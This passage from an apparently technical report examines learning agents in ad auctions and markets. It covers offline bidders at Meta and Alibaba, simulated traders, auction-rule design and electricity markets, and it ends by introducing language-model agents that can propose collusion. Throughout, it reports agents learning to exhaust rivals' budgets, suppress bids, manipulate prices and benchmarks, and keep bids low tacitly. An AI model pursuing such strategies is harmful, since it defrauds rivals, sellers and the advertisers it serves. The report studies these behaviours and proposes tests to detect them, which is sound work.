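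That gain comes from exhausting a rival's budget, not from choosing ads better. A simulation that tracks the rival's budget would reveal the gain, and a more realistic one would also let the rival change its bids. If the rival cuts its bids to $8 to make its budget last, the agent pays $8 for ads worth $5 and loses $3 on each.

Replay hides bid suppression for the same reason, since a bid of $1 against logged bids of $6 loses. An agent trained only on replays will not learn to suppress bids, but it might if it keeps learning after release.

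### Meta's bidder and the penalty on untried bids

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two production systems that learned from logs. In one, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues at Meta tuned an existing budget controller, a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, 2023). They considered an under-trained agent unsafe even on a small fraction of traffic, because a slightly worse policy could lose millions of dollars within hours.

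To make the log varied enough to learn from, the team randomly raised or lowered the controller's bids on part of the traffic for two weeks, typically by about 5% and never by more than 50%. This reduced performance by about half a percent and produced 1.2 billion minute-by-minute records from 200,000 campaigns.

A critic network then learned to predict the value of each possible bid. Its predictions are unreliable for bids unlike any in the log, and an agent that picks the bid with the highest predicted value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. Training therefore included a penalty that lowered the predicted value of untried bids relative to logged ones.

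The team used a campaign simulator to choose the size of the penalty. With a weight of 0.01 or no penalty, performance swung abruptly. With a weight of 1, the agent hardly improved on the controller. A weight of 0.1 gave a stable gain of more than 0.5%.

The live gains were smaller. In two one-week A/B tests, each covering about 50 billion impressions, Meta's performance metric rose by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%) and 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). At that rate, the improvement takes about six weeks to make up for the two weeks of data collection on the same amount of traffic.

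Keeping bids close to the logged ones probably also makes some manipulation less likely. The $9 bid in the earlier example is 80% above the logged $5, well outside the range that Meta's data collection covered. But the tests provide little evidence about whether the agent served advertisers better. Its reward was the value of the auctions it won, such as the value of a conversion, so any fault in how Meta measures that value affects both the training and the test. Meta's revenue rose in both tests, which could mean better results for advertisers, higher spending or both. The interference described in the previous section could also affect the A/B tests.

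### Alibaba's bidder and the effect of competition

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, built an agent that bids for search ads on Alibaba's shopping platform. Every hour, the agent picks one of 100 settings for a model that sets the bid in each auction. The team chose hourly decisions because auctions differ from day to day when compared second by second, but follow similar hourly patterns. They trained the agent by replaying complete auction logs, using predicted conversion rates in place of actual sales. The system could process 200 billion simulated auctions in about two hours.

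In a live test on ten ads with no keywords in common, the agent raised the value of purchases per unit of ad spending by 35.0% compared with the platform's keyword bidding. In the next test, 1,000 ads competed with each other, and the gain was 6.3% when each agent learned only from its own ad's purchases. Rawat attributes the drop to competition, because each agent's bids raise the others' costs. That is plausible, but the two tests used different ads, which could also explain some of the drop.

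The 1,000 ads themselves provide a better comparison. Zhao and colleagues also tried a shared reward, which added all the advertisers' purchases to each agent's own.

| Change compared with keyword bidding, 1,000 ads | Own reward only | Own plus shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase value per unit of spending | +6.3% | +13.0% |
| Conversion rate | +3.1% | +12.6% |
| Price per click | −3.4% | −0.7% |

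Agents that share a reward can game it by not bidding against each other. That would make clicks much cheaper, but with the shared reward their price hardly fell. Nearly all of the gain came from clicks leading to purchases more often. With separate rewards, about half of the gain came from cheaper clicks. The table therefore shows no sign of bid suppression, although it covers only one day.

An agent trained on a shared reward also no longer serves only its own advertiser. It may give up a sale its advertiser would have won if a competitor would gain more from that sale. A platform that runs all the agents can impose a shared reward, but an advertiser may not want one.

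### Simulated agents that manipulate prices

In a simulation, developers can watch an agent try strategies that would be harmful or illegal in a real market. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent to trade one asset over 21 steps. The agent had to start and finish with none of the asset, and prices had no trend of their own, so any reliable profit had to come from the effect of its trades on the price.

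In their model, a trade of size v permanently moves the price by

θ × v^0.1,

up for a purchase and down for a sale, where θ is a small constant (0.0001). This impact is non-linear, so small trades move the price almost as much as large ones. The trader also faces a temporary cost. Buying v units costs 3θv more per unit than the last price, and selling v units brings 3θv less.

Buying 0.05 units moves the price by 0.74θ, about three quarters as much as buying a whole unit. A trader who does this 20 times pays an average of 7.2θ above the starting price and pushes the price up by 14.8θ. Selling the whole unit in the last step then brings 11.8θ above the starting price (14.8θ − 3θ), for a profit of 4.6θ. If impact were proportional to size, the purchases would raise the price by only 1θ, and the same trades would lose 2.6θ.

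The agent had no access to the formula or its constants. It used deep deterministic policy gradient, a method in which one network chooses the trades and another, the critic, estimates their value. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy over 20 steps and sell everything in the last. Its average profit was 0.0005, or about 5θ, at the two lower levels of volatility tested.

Tsaknaki and colleagues could not distinguish the agent's profit from zero in 1,000 test rounds at the highest noise level, which they based on Microsoft's share price. At that level, the result of a single round typically varies by about 0.043, so a profit of 0.0005 per round would take roughly 30,000 rounds to detect. A developer looking for manipulation should therefore reduce the random noise in the simulator.

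Estimation error was a bigger obstacle for a competing method, which was given the correct formula but had to estimate its constants. One set of 500 simulated orders at the middle volatility gave an exponent of 0.79 instead of 0.1. Strategies based on samples of that size lost an average of 0.26 per round. With 5,000 orders, the method roughly broke even at the middle volatility and earned 0.0013 at the lowest, more than the learning agent. So a trader who plans from a fitted model can miss a profit because of estimation error, while an agent that learns by trial and error may still find it.

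The paper's reward formula makes the agent's discovery less impressive, however. As printed, the formula rewards the agent immediately for the money it spends on purchases, and the rule that it must finish with no holdings forces the final sale. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead, which is equally profitable in this symmetrical model. The agent may have learned only to keep its trades small and to trade in the direction that was rewarded immediately, while the closing rule forced the trades that completed the manipulation.

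An agent can also profit outside the market where it trades. In a simulation by Shearer and colleagues (2022), a profit-maximising agent learned to move a financial benchmark, a published price that other contracts refer to. Suppose raising a benchmark by 10 cents costs an agent $500 in bad trades, but the agent also gains $1,000 on contracts it holds on 10,000 units. If a test scored only the trades, the agent would look like a bad trader and its manipulation would go undetected.

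Other simulated traders have learned to mislead others about supply and demand by placing orders that were not meant to be filled. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that the agent in an experiment by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2016) learned only when to use manipulative orders that the designers had defined in advance. In Mizuta's (2020) artificial market, a genetic algorithm learned on its own to drive up the price and then sell to trend-following traders.

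Neither tactic carries over directly to ad auctions. An advertiser cannot resell an ad that people have already seen, and ad bids are usually sealed and settled at once, so rivals do not see them in advance. But past bids can still move later prices by draining rivals' budgets or changing what their agents learn. The $9 bids in the replay example are the closest equivalent to an order that a trader does not want filled, since they work only if they lose. If a platform sets its reserve prices from past bids, those bids also act as a benchmark, and an agent could bid low to get a lower reserve later.

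### Chaos in simulated markets

A simulation with reacting rivals may not predict what will happen, even if every rule in it is correct. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies second-price auctions in which the bidders are value maximisers with a target return but no budget. Each agent raises its bid multiplier when its return is above target and lowers it when its return is below.

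One of their examples needs only a single agent and fixed reserve prices. Each unit of ad space is worth $1, and the reserve prices are spread evenly upwards from zero. An agent with multiplier m buys m units for m²/2 dollars, so if its target is to break even, the right multiplier is 2. After each round it updates

m ← m + η × (m − m²/2),

where η is the learning rate. With a small η, the multiplier settles at 2. With η = 3 and a start at 1, it goes to 2.5, 0.63, 1.91, 2.16 and so on without settling. After eight updates it is 1.71. Had it started at 1.01, it would be 0.01. Theorem 4.8 shows that this update is a rescaled version of the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos.

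Theorem 4.3 proves chaos for two agents and two ads, where each agent values its preferred ad at v and the other at 1. The agents start with the same multiplier m and update it by m ← m × exp(η × (v − m)). The proof requires the learning rate η to be at least the larger of 1 and ln(3v − 1)/(v − 1), which is 1.61 for v = 2. Theorem 4.6 shows that this type of update is sensitive to its starting point in infinitely many markets. These results depend on large learning rates, and in the two-agent example the chaos disappears if the agents never let their multipliers fall below 1.

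Agents that adjust in small steps can still produce chaos. Theorem 3.7 covers continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small, and shows that a suitably designed market can imitate a broad class of systems to any desired accuracy. In these systems, each variable stays within bounds, responds linearly to the others, and can respond non-linearly only to itself. The class includes Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaos.

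The theorem proves the imitation, but the evidence that the resulting market is chaotic comes from a numerical simulation. Anagnostides and colleagues found that a small difference between two simulated paths doubled about every five units of time. They built that market for the purpose, with many carefully chosen reserve prices, so the result does not show how common chaos is in real ad markets.

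A developer may therefore be able to predict very little from one simulated run. It is better to run many simulations from slightly different starting points and compare the averages, which can be stable even when the individual paths are not. In the two-agent example, average revenue and the total value of the ads to their winners matched the levels without chaos, but in the single-agent example both fell far below them.

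### Why low regret for one agent is not low regret for all

An agent may show low regret in tests because its rivals' bids follow a stable pattern. The square-root guarantee from the first section depends on such stability. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) proves that no fast algorithm can give every bidder a comparable guarantee at the same time.

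Theorem 4.1 covers utility maximisers with budgets, and Theorem 5.1 covers value maximisers with return targets. Both assume repeated second-price auctions in which the bidders' values are redrawn from the same distribution for each auction. Each bidder scales its value by a multiplier chosen before it sees the item. The theorems also assume that no fast algorithm exists for PPAD-hard problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

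Under these assumptions, take any bidding method whose computing time grows no faster than a power of the market's size, and any ε between 0 and 1. There are arbitrarily large markets with n bidders and T auctions in which at least one bidder's expected regret, or the amount by which it breaks its limit, is more than

T / (C × n^ε),

where C is a constant and T grows as a power of n. The average loss per auction is therefore at least 1/(C × n^ε). Because ε can be as small as one likes, a larger market need not reduce this loss by much.

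The result holds even if the platform coordinates every agent's multiplier. A platform therefore cannot promise all its advertisers, in every market, an outcome close to the best they could have had in hindsight. This is a worst-case result that may not describe typical markets, and weaker guarantees are possible. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Gaitonde and colleagues that guarantees at least half of the best possible total value when all agents pace their budgets by a standard method. This total counts each bidder's value only up to its budget.

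The paper also offers a practical warning sign. For a bidder with a budget and a bid multiplier m, let μ = 1/m − 1. Theorem 3.1 states that

regret ≥ (σ/2) × Σ(μ − average μ)² + μ* × unspent budget − Δ,

where the sum runs over all auctions, μ* is the best fixed μ in hindsight and Δ is at most the value of one item. The constant σ is larger when the bidder's gain changes more smoothly with its spending, and the theorem applies only if σ is above zero. If the multiplier alternates between 1 and 0.5, μ alternates between 0 and 1, and a bidder that stays within its budget loses at least σ/8 per auction, apart from Δ. Large swings in the multiplier therefore indicate high regret, but a steady multiplier does not prove that regret is low.

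Three bidders are enough to produce such swings. In the paper's example, bidder 1 sets the price that bidder 2 pays, bidder 2 sets bidder 3's, and bidder 3 sets bidder 1's. If bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 pays more and lowers its bids. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its bids, which makes bidder 1 pay more and bid less. With two common kinds of bidding algorithm, the multipliers kept cycling and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. With one of the algorithms, this happened even when longer runs used smaller steps.

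### A test plan

A bidding agent needs to be tested alongside other agents as well as alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, in ways that can't be predicted by analysing each one alone. The plan below therefore starts with one agent and fixed prices, then adds adaptive rivals and copies of the agent.

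| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replay days that were not used in training | The advertiser's real goal improves along with the score | Only the score improves, or the gain depends on bids far outside the log |
| Let the agent update repeatedly at fixed prices | The multiplier settles | It keeps swinging, or a tiny change in the start changes the result |
| Simulate rivals with fixed bids, then let them adapt | Most of the profit remains | The profit disappears when rivals adapt, or appears only when they do |
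| Give the same agent to many advertisers | Gains may shrink, but they come from better choices of ads | Gains vanish, or come mainly from lower prices |
| Offer worthless ads in a simulation with little noise | The agent bids almost nothing for them | It bids on them and earns more elsewhere |
| Run a live trial with a hard budget | Sales, costs and prices match the simulation | The agent breaks a limit, or prices move in ways the simulation did not predict |

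The third test uses several versions of the same rival. In the replay example, the $9 bids earn nothing against a rival with fixed bids and no budget limit, earn $36 against one that can run out of money, and lose money against one that lowers its bids, so the profit depends on a rival's failure to adapt. Profit that appears only when rivals react deserves investigation but isn't proof of manipulation, since the rivals may have moved to other ads. The test could start from AuctionNet, the simulated market described earlier.

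Like the rule that made the simulated trader finish with nothing, the worthless ads remove the ordinary reason to bid, so any remaining bids need another explanation. An agent that always multiplies its estimated values by a single factor will bid zero on these ads however it behaves elsewhere. For such an agent, it is better to check whether the multiplier rises in auctions that the agent loses.

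Like a holdout experiment, a live trial is poor at detecting small improvements. Distinguishing an improvement as small as Meta's 0.17% from chance would take about 2.7 million sales in each half of an A/B test. A trial on 1% of traffic may also be too small to move prices or exhaust a rival's budget, so the developer should expand it in steps and compare the gain per dollar at each step. Competition between copies of the agent should normally reduce that gain, as it may have done at Alibaba. If the gain rises instead, the agent may be profiting from its influence on prices.

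An agent that keeps learning can pass every test and then change its behavior. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that one-time validation is inadequate for such agents in finance, and the same reasoning applies to ad auctions. The simplest solution is to release a fixed version, let a copy keep learning in the simulator, and repeat the tests before the copy replaces the version that bids. If the live agent has to learn, the developer can restrict its multiplier to the tested range and stop the agent when the multiplier reaches either end of that range.

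## Choosing auction rules when the bidders are learning

An advertiser can stop its own agent from learning, but an auctioneer sets the rules for whatever agents turn up, including some that learn as they bid. In simulations, two learning agents can pay nearly the full value of an item or a quarter of it, depending on the rules. However, a rule that works well against one kind of agent can work badly against another.

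### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a version of the trial-and-error learner from the first section, which usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. In Q-learning, the estimate for each bid is called a Q-value and covers everything the agent expects to earn from now on if it makes that bid next. After each auction, the agent updates the Q-value of the bid it made:

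Q(bid) ← Q(bid) + α × [profit + γ × (highest Q-value) − Q(bid)].

The learning rate α sets how far the Q-value moves, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much future profit counts.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) set the learning rate α to 0.05 and the discount factor γ to 0.99. With this discount factor, an agent that earns 0.35 in every auction ends up with a Q-value of 35, because 0.35 + 0.99 × 35 = 35. The agents' only memory of past auctions is their Q-values.

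### Why two Q-learners settle on low bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz let two learning agents compete repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The agents could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and standard theory predicts bids at or near the top of that range. In 1,000 simulations of 1,000,000 auctions each, once the bids had settled, the seller earned an average of 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction.

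This example shows how the bids stay low. Agents A and B both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, and a coin toss settles ties, so each earns 0.35 on average. Their Q-values for bidding 0.35 are slightly below 35, and those for all other bids are lower. Then A happens to bid 0.35. The table uses the average profit for ties.

| After auction | Bids (A, B) | A's Q-values for 0.30 and 0.35 | B's Q-values for 0.30 and 0.35 |
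|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30, 0.30 | 35.000, 34.990 | 35.000, 34.988 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.30 | 35.000, 35.006 | 34.983, 34.988 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.35 | 35.000, 35.004 | 34.983, 34.987 |
| 6 | 0.35, 0.35 | 35.000, 34.999 | 34.983, 34.982 |

In auction 1, A wins for certain and earns 0.65, so 0.35 becomes its best bid. B earns nothing, which makes 0.30 look worse than 0.35 to B as well. From auction 2 on they tie at 0.35, where each wins as often as before but pays more. Their Q-values for 0.35 slip a little each time, while those for 0.30 stay put because nobody is bidding 0.30. After five ties, 0.30 looks better to both, and in auction 7 they return to it. (The starting values make them return together. Usually one returns first, loses and goes back up, so the pair needs some luck to meet at the lower bid.)

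A bigger jump also tends to end at a low bid. If A had tried 0.60, it would have won with a profit of 0.40, but through later experiments it would find that 0.35 also wins and earns 0.65. Because A earns more by winning narrowly, its bid drifts down towards B's, and the two next compete at a low level. In a second-price auction, A pays B's bid of 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no incentive to lower its bid, and B has to raise its own to A's level to compete.

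Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations. The first was that second-price auctions are easier to learn because bidding one's value is always a best choice. But bidding also stayed competitive when the price was the runner-up's bid with a small share of the winner's own mixed in, a rule under which no bid is always best. Low bids gradually became more common as the weight on the winner's bid grew. The second explanation was that first-price agents rarely find a profitable higher bid by chance. Restricting agents' experiments to neighbouring bids removes most of this disadvantage, but it hardly changed the results. The third was that second-price agents never discover low bids. When both agents started at 0.40, the second-price pair still returned to competitive bids, while the first-price pair stayed low. An artificial push towards lower bids produced low bids in both formats,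 which supports the explanation based on narrow wins.

### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google moved its display auctions to first-price rules, it also began telling each bidder the minimum bid that would have won. With that number, an agent can calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its Q-values after each auction, instead of only the Q-value for the bid it placed.

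In the example, this keeps bids from falling back. While both agents bid 0.35, each can calculate that 0.30 would have lost, so its Q-value for 0.30 falls by about 0.017 per auction, roughly fourteen times as fast as its Q-value for 0.35. Each can also calculate that 0.40 would have won for certain, so the agents raise their bids. In 500 simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz, bids climbed to about 0.90. They stopped there because a tie at 0.90 and a certain win at 0.95 both earn 0.05.

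The result depends on agents using the information in this way. An agent that remembers past bids could instead use the information to notice when a rival bids more and retaliate. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn about this possibility but do not test it.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) gives reason for caution. In simulations with Q-learners whose values were fixed at 1, agents that updated every Q-value brought the seller about 9% less revenue than agents that updated one at a time, if the paper's tables label the two settings correctly. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite, and Rawat does not discuss the conflict. Letting agents take the previous winning bid into account raised revenue by about 4% when values were fixed but reduced it by about 22% when values varied between auctions.

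### Whether other agents do the same

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024; first posted in 2023) reproduced the low first-price bids and then varied the agents. In the original set-up, every Q-value starts at 100, which is more than any bid can earn. When the Q-values started at zero and the rate of experimentation was constant, the agents reached competitive bids. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to the competitive level.

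Bichler and colleagues then tried Exp3, an algorithm that chooses bids at random but favours those that have earned more. Two Exp3 agents soon bid competitively. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 agent also did, but took longer. Most other pairings of common algorithms had the same result, except for a few that matched simple learners with certain Q-learners. If variety among agents protects competition, a platform that supplies most of its advertisers with the same agent may be removing that protection, but Bichler and colleagues did not test a platform's own autobidder.

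Rawat's study is broader, with six experiments that vary the market and the agents' settings together. Two use Q-learning, and two use contextual bandits, which predict each bid's profit from information about the current auction and do not plan ahead. The bandit algorithms are LinUCB, which adds a bonus to bids whose profit is uncertain, and Thompson sampling, which draws its predictions at random from a range of plausible ones. The last two experiments use agents that pace a budget with a bid multiplier, as autobidders do.

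| Agents | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Difference | Going from two bidders to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 0.819 | 0.813 | +1% | +21% |
| Q-learning, varying values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11% | +24% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19% | +57% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −9% | +21% |
| Budget pacing, feedback rule | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9% | +54% |
| Budget pacing, spending controller | 4,109 | 3,193 | +29% | +37% |

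The first four rows show revenue per auction, and the last two show revenue per 1,000 auctions. The last column shows the gain from two extra bidders as a share of mean revenue. Rawat's summary lists the effect of competition in the four learning experiments as about 11% to 29% of mean revenue, but those figures are regression coefficients, which measure half the change from two bidders to four.

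The number of bidders had a larger effect than any learning setting. Raising γ from 0 to 0.95 still reduced revenue by 11% in the first experiment, so Rawat overstates this in calling the learning settings negligible. In the pacing experiments, budget size had the largest effect. Quadrupling budgets raised revenue by 94% of the mean with the feedback rule and by 72% with the spending controller. Adding bidders also raised revenue in those experiments, partly because each one brought its own budget.

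First-price auctions earn more from pacing agents, but these agents adjust their bids to their budgets without also shading them to account for the winner paying its own bid. An agent with plenty of money therefore bids close to its full value under either rule, and the first-price rule charges it more. Rawat's coefficients fit this explanation. With the spending controller, the first-price advantage is about 6% when budgets are tight and 41% when they are loose. With the feedback rule, the advantage is close to zero for value maximisers and about 30% for utility maximisers, which would have the strongest reason to shade in a real first-price auction. A seller should not expect the full 9% to 29% gain from well-designed agents.

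Other work cited by Rawat does support first-price auctions for bidders with budgets. Fikioris and Tardos (2023) proved that if all such bidders have low regret, the total value they obtain, with each bidder's value capped at their budget, is at least about 41% of the maximum. Second-price auctions have no such minimum. The result concerns efficiency and doesn't imply that the seller earns more.

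### Tacit collusion or failed exploration

Tacit collusion occurs when bidders keep bids low through their responses to one another, without an agreement. In the clearest form, agents learn to punish any rival that bids higher, which makes higher bids unprofitable. Rawat, following Calvano and colleagues (2023), calls this genuine collusion. Collusion is spurious if bids are low only because the agents experimented too little to find better ones.

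Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents cannot learn to punish, because they do not remember what a rival did. The low bids also seem to occur only under particular conditions. Adding up Rawat's published effects for the closest set-up (two bidders, a high γ and one Q-value updated at a time) gives first-price revenue only about 0.02 below second-price revenue, compared with a gap of 0.71 in the original study. Rawat's agents begin by choosing every bid at random and experiment less and less over most of the run, whereas the agents in the original study start by experimenting in only 2.5% of auctions.

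But stopping experiments too soon does not fully explain the low bids in the original study. When Banchio and Skrzypacz had agents experiment at a constant rate of 0.1% for 100 million auctions, first-price bids were still low most of the time. Bichler and colleagues used a constant rate of 2.5% and saw bids repeatedly return to low levels. Most likely, the agents' reactions to each other do keep bids low, but neither agent has learned a strategy for keeping them there. Whether that counts as tacit collusion depends partly on how the term is defined.

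Low bids can also be what the agents' goals call for. Bichler and colleagues calculated the best first-price bids for agents that maximise return on investment, meaning profit divided by cost. Take two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a reserve price of 0.05. A bidder with a value of 1 should bid 0.50 to maximise profit, but only

1 / (1 + ln(1/0.05)) = 0.25

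to maximise return on investment. That is almost the same as the 0.24 from the Q-learners, although here neither agent has made a mistake or responded to the other's past bids. With three bidders, the best bid rises to 0.51. In a second-price auction, both kinds of agent do best by bidding their values. An exchange that loses revenue after switching to first-price rules may therefore have bidders with this goal instead of a collusion problem.

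There is some evidence of weaker competition in real markets, but it does not establish the cause. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software, but margins did not change where a station had no local rival. The paper also notes that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

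The cause of low revenue matters because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. If agents have explored too little, telling them the minimum winning bid is a simple fix. If they remember and punish each other's bids, the same information helps them monitor each other. If they maximise return on investment, they are already bidding as well as they can, so better information changes little. A second-price rule or more bidders would help in that case. If their budgets are small, the seller can only earn more by bringing more money into the auction.

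Switching to second-price rules protects a seller from simple Q-learners, but it can also leave the seller more exposed to agents with memory, which can take turns winning. Suppose A is due to win. A bids 0.95, B bids 0.05, and A pays 0.05. If B tries to win out of turn, it has to match A's 0.95 and gains almost nothing. Under first-price rules, A would have to bid low to profit, so B could easily outbid it. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's calculations, taking turns in a second-price auction is stable even for bidders with a discount factor of 0.03, which means they give future profits almost no weight. In a first-price auction, the discount factor must be at least 0.63.

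### Learning agents in electricity markets

In wholesale electricity markets, the learning agents are often sellers, so the equivalent of bidding too little is asking too much. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power plants on a small grid and trained the plants' agents in 18 versions of the market, with different levels of demand, production costs and line capacity. Each agent remembered its own past offers, output and profit, and the prices across the grid, but never saw its rivals' offers.

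Prices were modestly above the competitive level when lines had unlimited capacity and much higher when they did not. High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because a plant behind a congested line can charge more whatever its rivals do. The researchers therefore selected three suspicious cases, all with limited lines, and ran three tests:

- **Force one plant to undercut the others.** In the two cases with low demand, rivals responded by cutting their own offers and later went back to high ones. In the third case, with medium demand, they did not.
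- **Let the plants take turns maximising their immediate profit.** In the low-demand cases, the plants gained at first but then generally earned less than before. The third case showed no such pattern.
- **Retrain the agents with almost no memory or concern for the future.** The researchers expected prices to fall, but offers did not fall consistently. In the low-demand cases, however, the punishment disappeared, and the researchers counted this as support for collusion.

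They conclude that the low-demand cases are consistent with tacit collusion and that the third case reflects market power that the grid creates. The retraining test suggests that the grid also accounts for part of the high prices in the low-demand cases.

The Q-learning example shows why forcing a change in one agent's bid is not enough to identify punishment. B moved from 0.30 to 0.35 after A did, and then both went back. B had no memory of A's bid, so it could not have been punishing A, even though the pattern looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Repeating the test with the agents' memory removed, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did, helps to distinguish punishment from behavior that only resembles it.

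Their study shows that learning agents can behave this way, but gives little evidence of how often they would. It covers three cases chosen because they looked suspicious, on a grid adapted from one designed to allow strong collusion. During training, the part of each agent that evaluates its choices could also use information about the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share. The study leaves countermeasures to future work. In the third case, the obvious countermeasure is to add line capacity, since changing how the agents learn would leave the bottleneck in place.

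### One party bidding for several advertisers

Agents controlled by the same party don't have to learn to cooperate. An agency may bid for several competing advertisers, or a large retailer may run many campaigns that compete for the same ad space. In *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simple arrangement for second-price auctions in which the group member with the highest value in each auction bids and the others bid zero.

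Suppose an ad is worth $10 to one member and $6 to another, and the highest outside bid is $4. Both members are value maximisers that currently bid 1.5 times their values. If they bid separately, they bid $15 and $9, and the winner pays $9. If they bid together, they submit only the $15 bid, and the winner pays $4. The $5 saved gives the winner slack in its return target, so its agent can buy other ads that cost more than they are worth.

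The arrangement has a risk, because a member that bids above its value may overpay to beat an outsider. Guan and colleagues prove that every member of a group with similar values gains surplus (value minus payment), however its agent overbids, if

E[max(v₂ − d, 0)] ≥ E[max(d − v₁, 0)],

where v₁ and v₂ are the highest and second-highest values in the group, d is the highest outside bid and E is the average over many auctions. The left side measures the saving from not competing with each other, and the right side the most that overbidding can cost. If the condition fails, some ways of overbidding leave the members worse off. For a standard family of learning agents with a return target, the group's total value does not fall in the long run even then.

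In one simulation, two members had values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outside bid lay between 0 and 0.9. Subtracting surplus from value gives the group's payments:

| Per auction | Bidding separately | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Value won by the group | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| Surplus | −0.011 | 0.220 |
| Group's payments | 0.654 | 0.446 |

The higher of the two values averages 0.667, so the coordinated pair won nearly every auction. When the condition holds, the agents learn to keep raising their bids, because what they save on most ads pays for the few that are too expensive. The seller then earns roughly the average outside bid, at least 30% less than before.

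The effect on the seller is less clear in the tests based on prices from a real ad exchange. In those tests, a group of four paid 0.77 per auction when coordinated, up from 0.66, because it won much more often. Guan and colleagues do not report what the outsiders paid, so the seller's total could have risen or fallen. They also leave first-price auctions for future work.

Feedback about winning bids does not help against this arrangement, because the members are holding back on purpose. A reserve price helps. In the $10 and $6 example, a reserve of $5 raises the price from $4 to $5. An auctioneer could also ban one party from bidding for competing advertisers, but would need to know who controls each account.

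### Comparing the options

| Option | Evidence | Cost or risk | Bidders it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price rule | 0.95 instead of 0.24 with two Q-learners; more revenue with bandits | Easy for bidders with memories to take turns; little protection from a coordinated group | Simple learners and agents that maximise return on investment |
| First-price rule | More revenue from pacing agents that do not shade | Low bids from some learners, and from agents that shade | Value maximisers with one multiplier each, for which it is also AIC |
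| Announcing the minimum winning bid | Restored competition between Q-learners in one study; Rawat's tables point the other way | Cheap, but may help agents with memories to punish | Learners that use it only to evaluate their own bids |
| Reserve price | +6% with fixed values, −19% with varying values and Thompson sampling | Unsold space if the seller sets it too high | A few bidders, or a coordinated group, whose values the seller can estimate |
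| More independent bidders | Higher revenue in all six of Rawat's experiments | Recruiting them takes time and money | Every kind tested |
| Randomised allocation | A theoretical gain in efficiency for two autobidders | The space sometimes goes to the bidder that values it less | Two value maximisers; untested against low bids |

Rawat attributes the mixed results for reserve prices to the learning algorithm, but the bidders' values also differed between experiments. A reserve of 0.5 never rules out a buyer when every bidder values the item at 1, but even a reserve of 0.3 leaves some items unsold when values vary between 0 and 1. With LinUCB agents, the reserve raised revenue with two bidders and reduced it with four, as one would expect if competition was already keeping prices up.

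A reserve can also become the price that learning agents settle on. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that very low bids are rare among Q-learners partly because such bids almost never win while the rival is still experimenting. When they added negative bids, which let an agent sit out an auction, pairs of agents settled on the lowest positive bid more often. Bids below a reserve also let an agent sit out. With a reserve of 0.2, most of the very low bids disappeared, but the seller still received far less than 0.95.

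Under randomised allocation, the higher bidder is more likely to win but not certain to. Rawat cites a proof by Mehta (2022) that, with two autobidders, some auctions of this kind are more efficient than a standard truthful auction, although the advantage fades as more bidders join. Randomness might also disrupt turn-taking among bidders, since a loss would no longer prove that a rival had broken the pattern. None of these studies tests that idea, so a platform that tried it would be risking its own revenue.

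Adding bidders is the safest choice because the auctioneer doesn't need to know why bids are low, but it does not always restore full competition. In first-price auctions, three Q-learners were less able than two to keep bids low when the discount factor γ was 0.99, but at 0.999 they kept bids low again. Adding an outside bidder who bid randomly did more to restore competition. The two learners then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have been best for them as a pair.

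The new bidders also have to be independent. Ten more accounts run by the same agency may add no competition, so an auctioneer should count the parties that decide the bids.

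## Letting language-model agents bid and negotiate

Bidders with separate owners can still coordinate if their agents talk to each other. The learners in the previous section start with no information about markets and need many auctions to settle on low bids. Language models are trained on text that describes cartels, price wars and bid rotation, so an agent built on one can propose a collusive scheme before the first auction. It can also message a rival in plain language, or write down a plan and follow it later. Its goal comes from written instructions, so changing the wording can change its bids.

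In nearly all the experiments below, the model chooses each bid or price itself instead of leaving that to an autobidder, so the experiments resemble slow markets with a few known participants more than online advertising.

### How one sentence moved the bids

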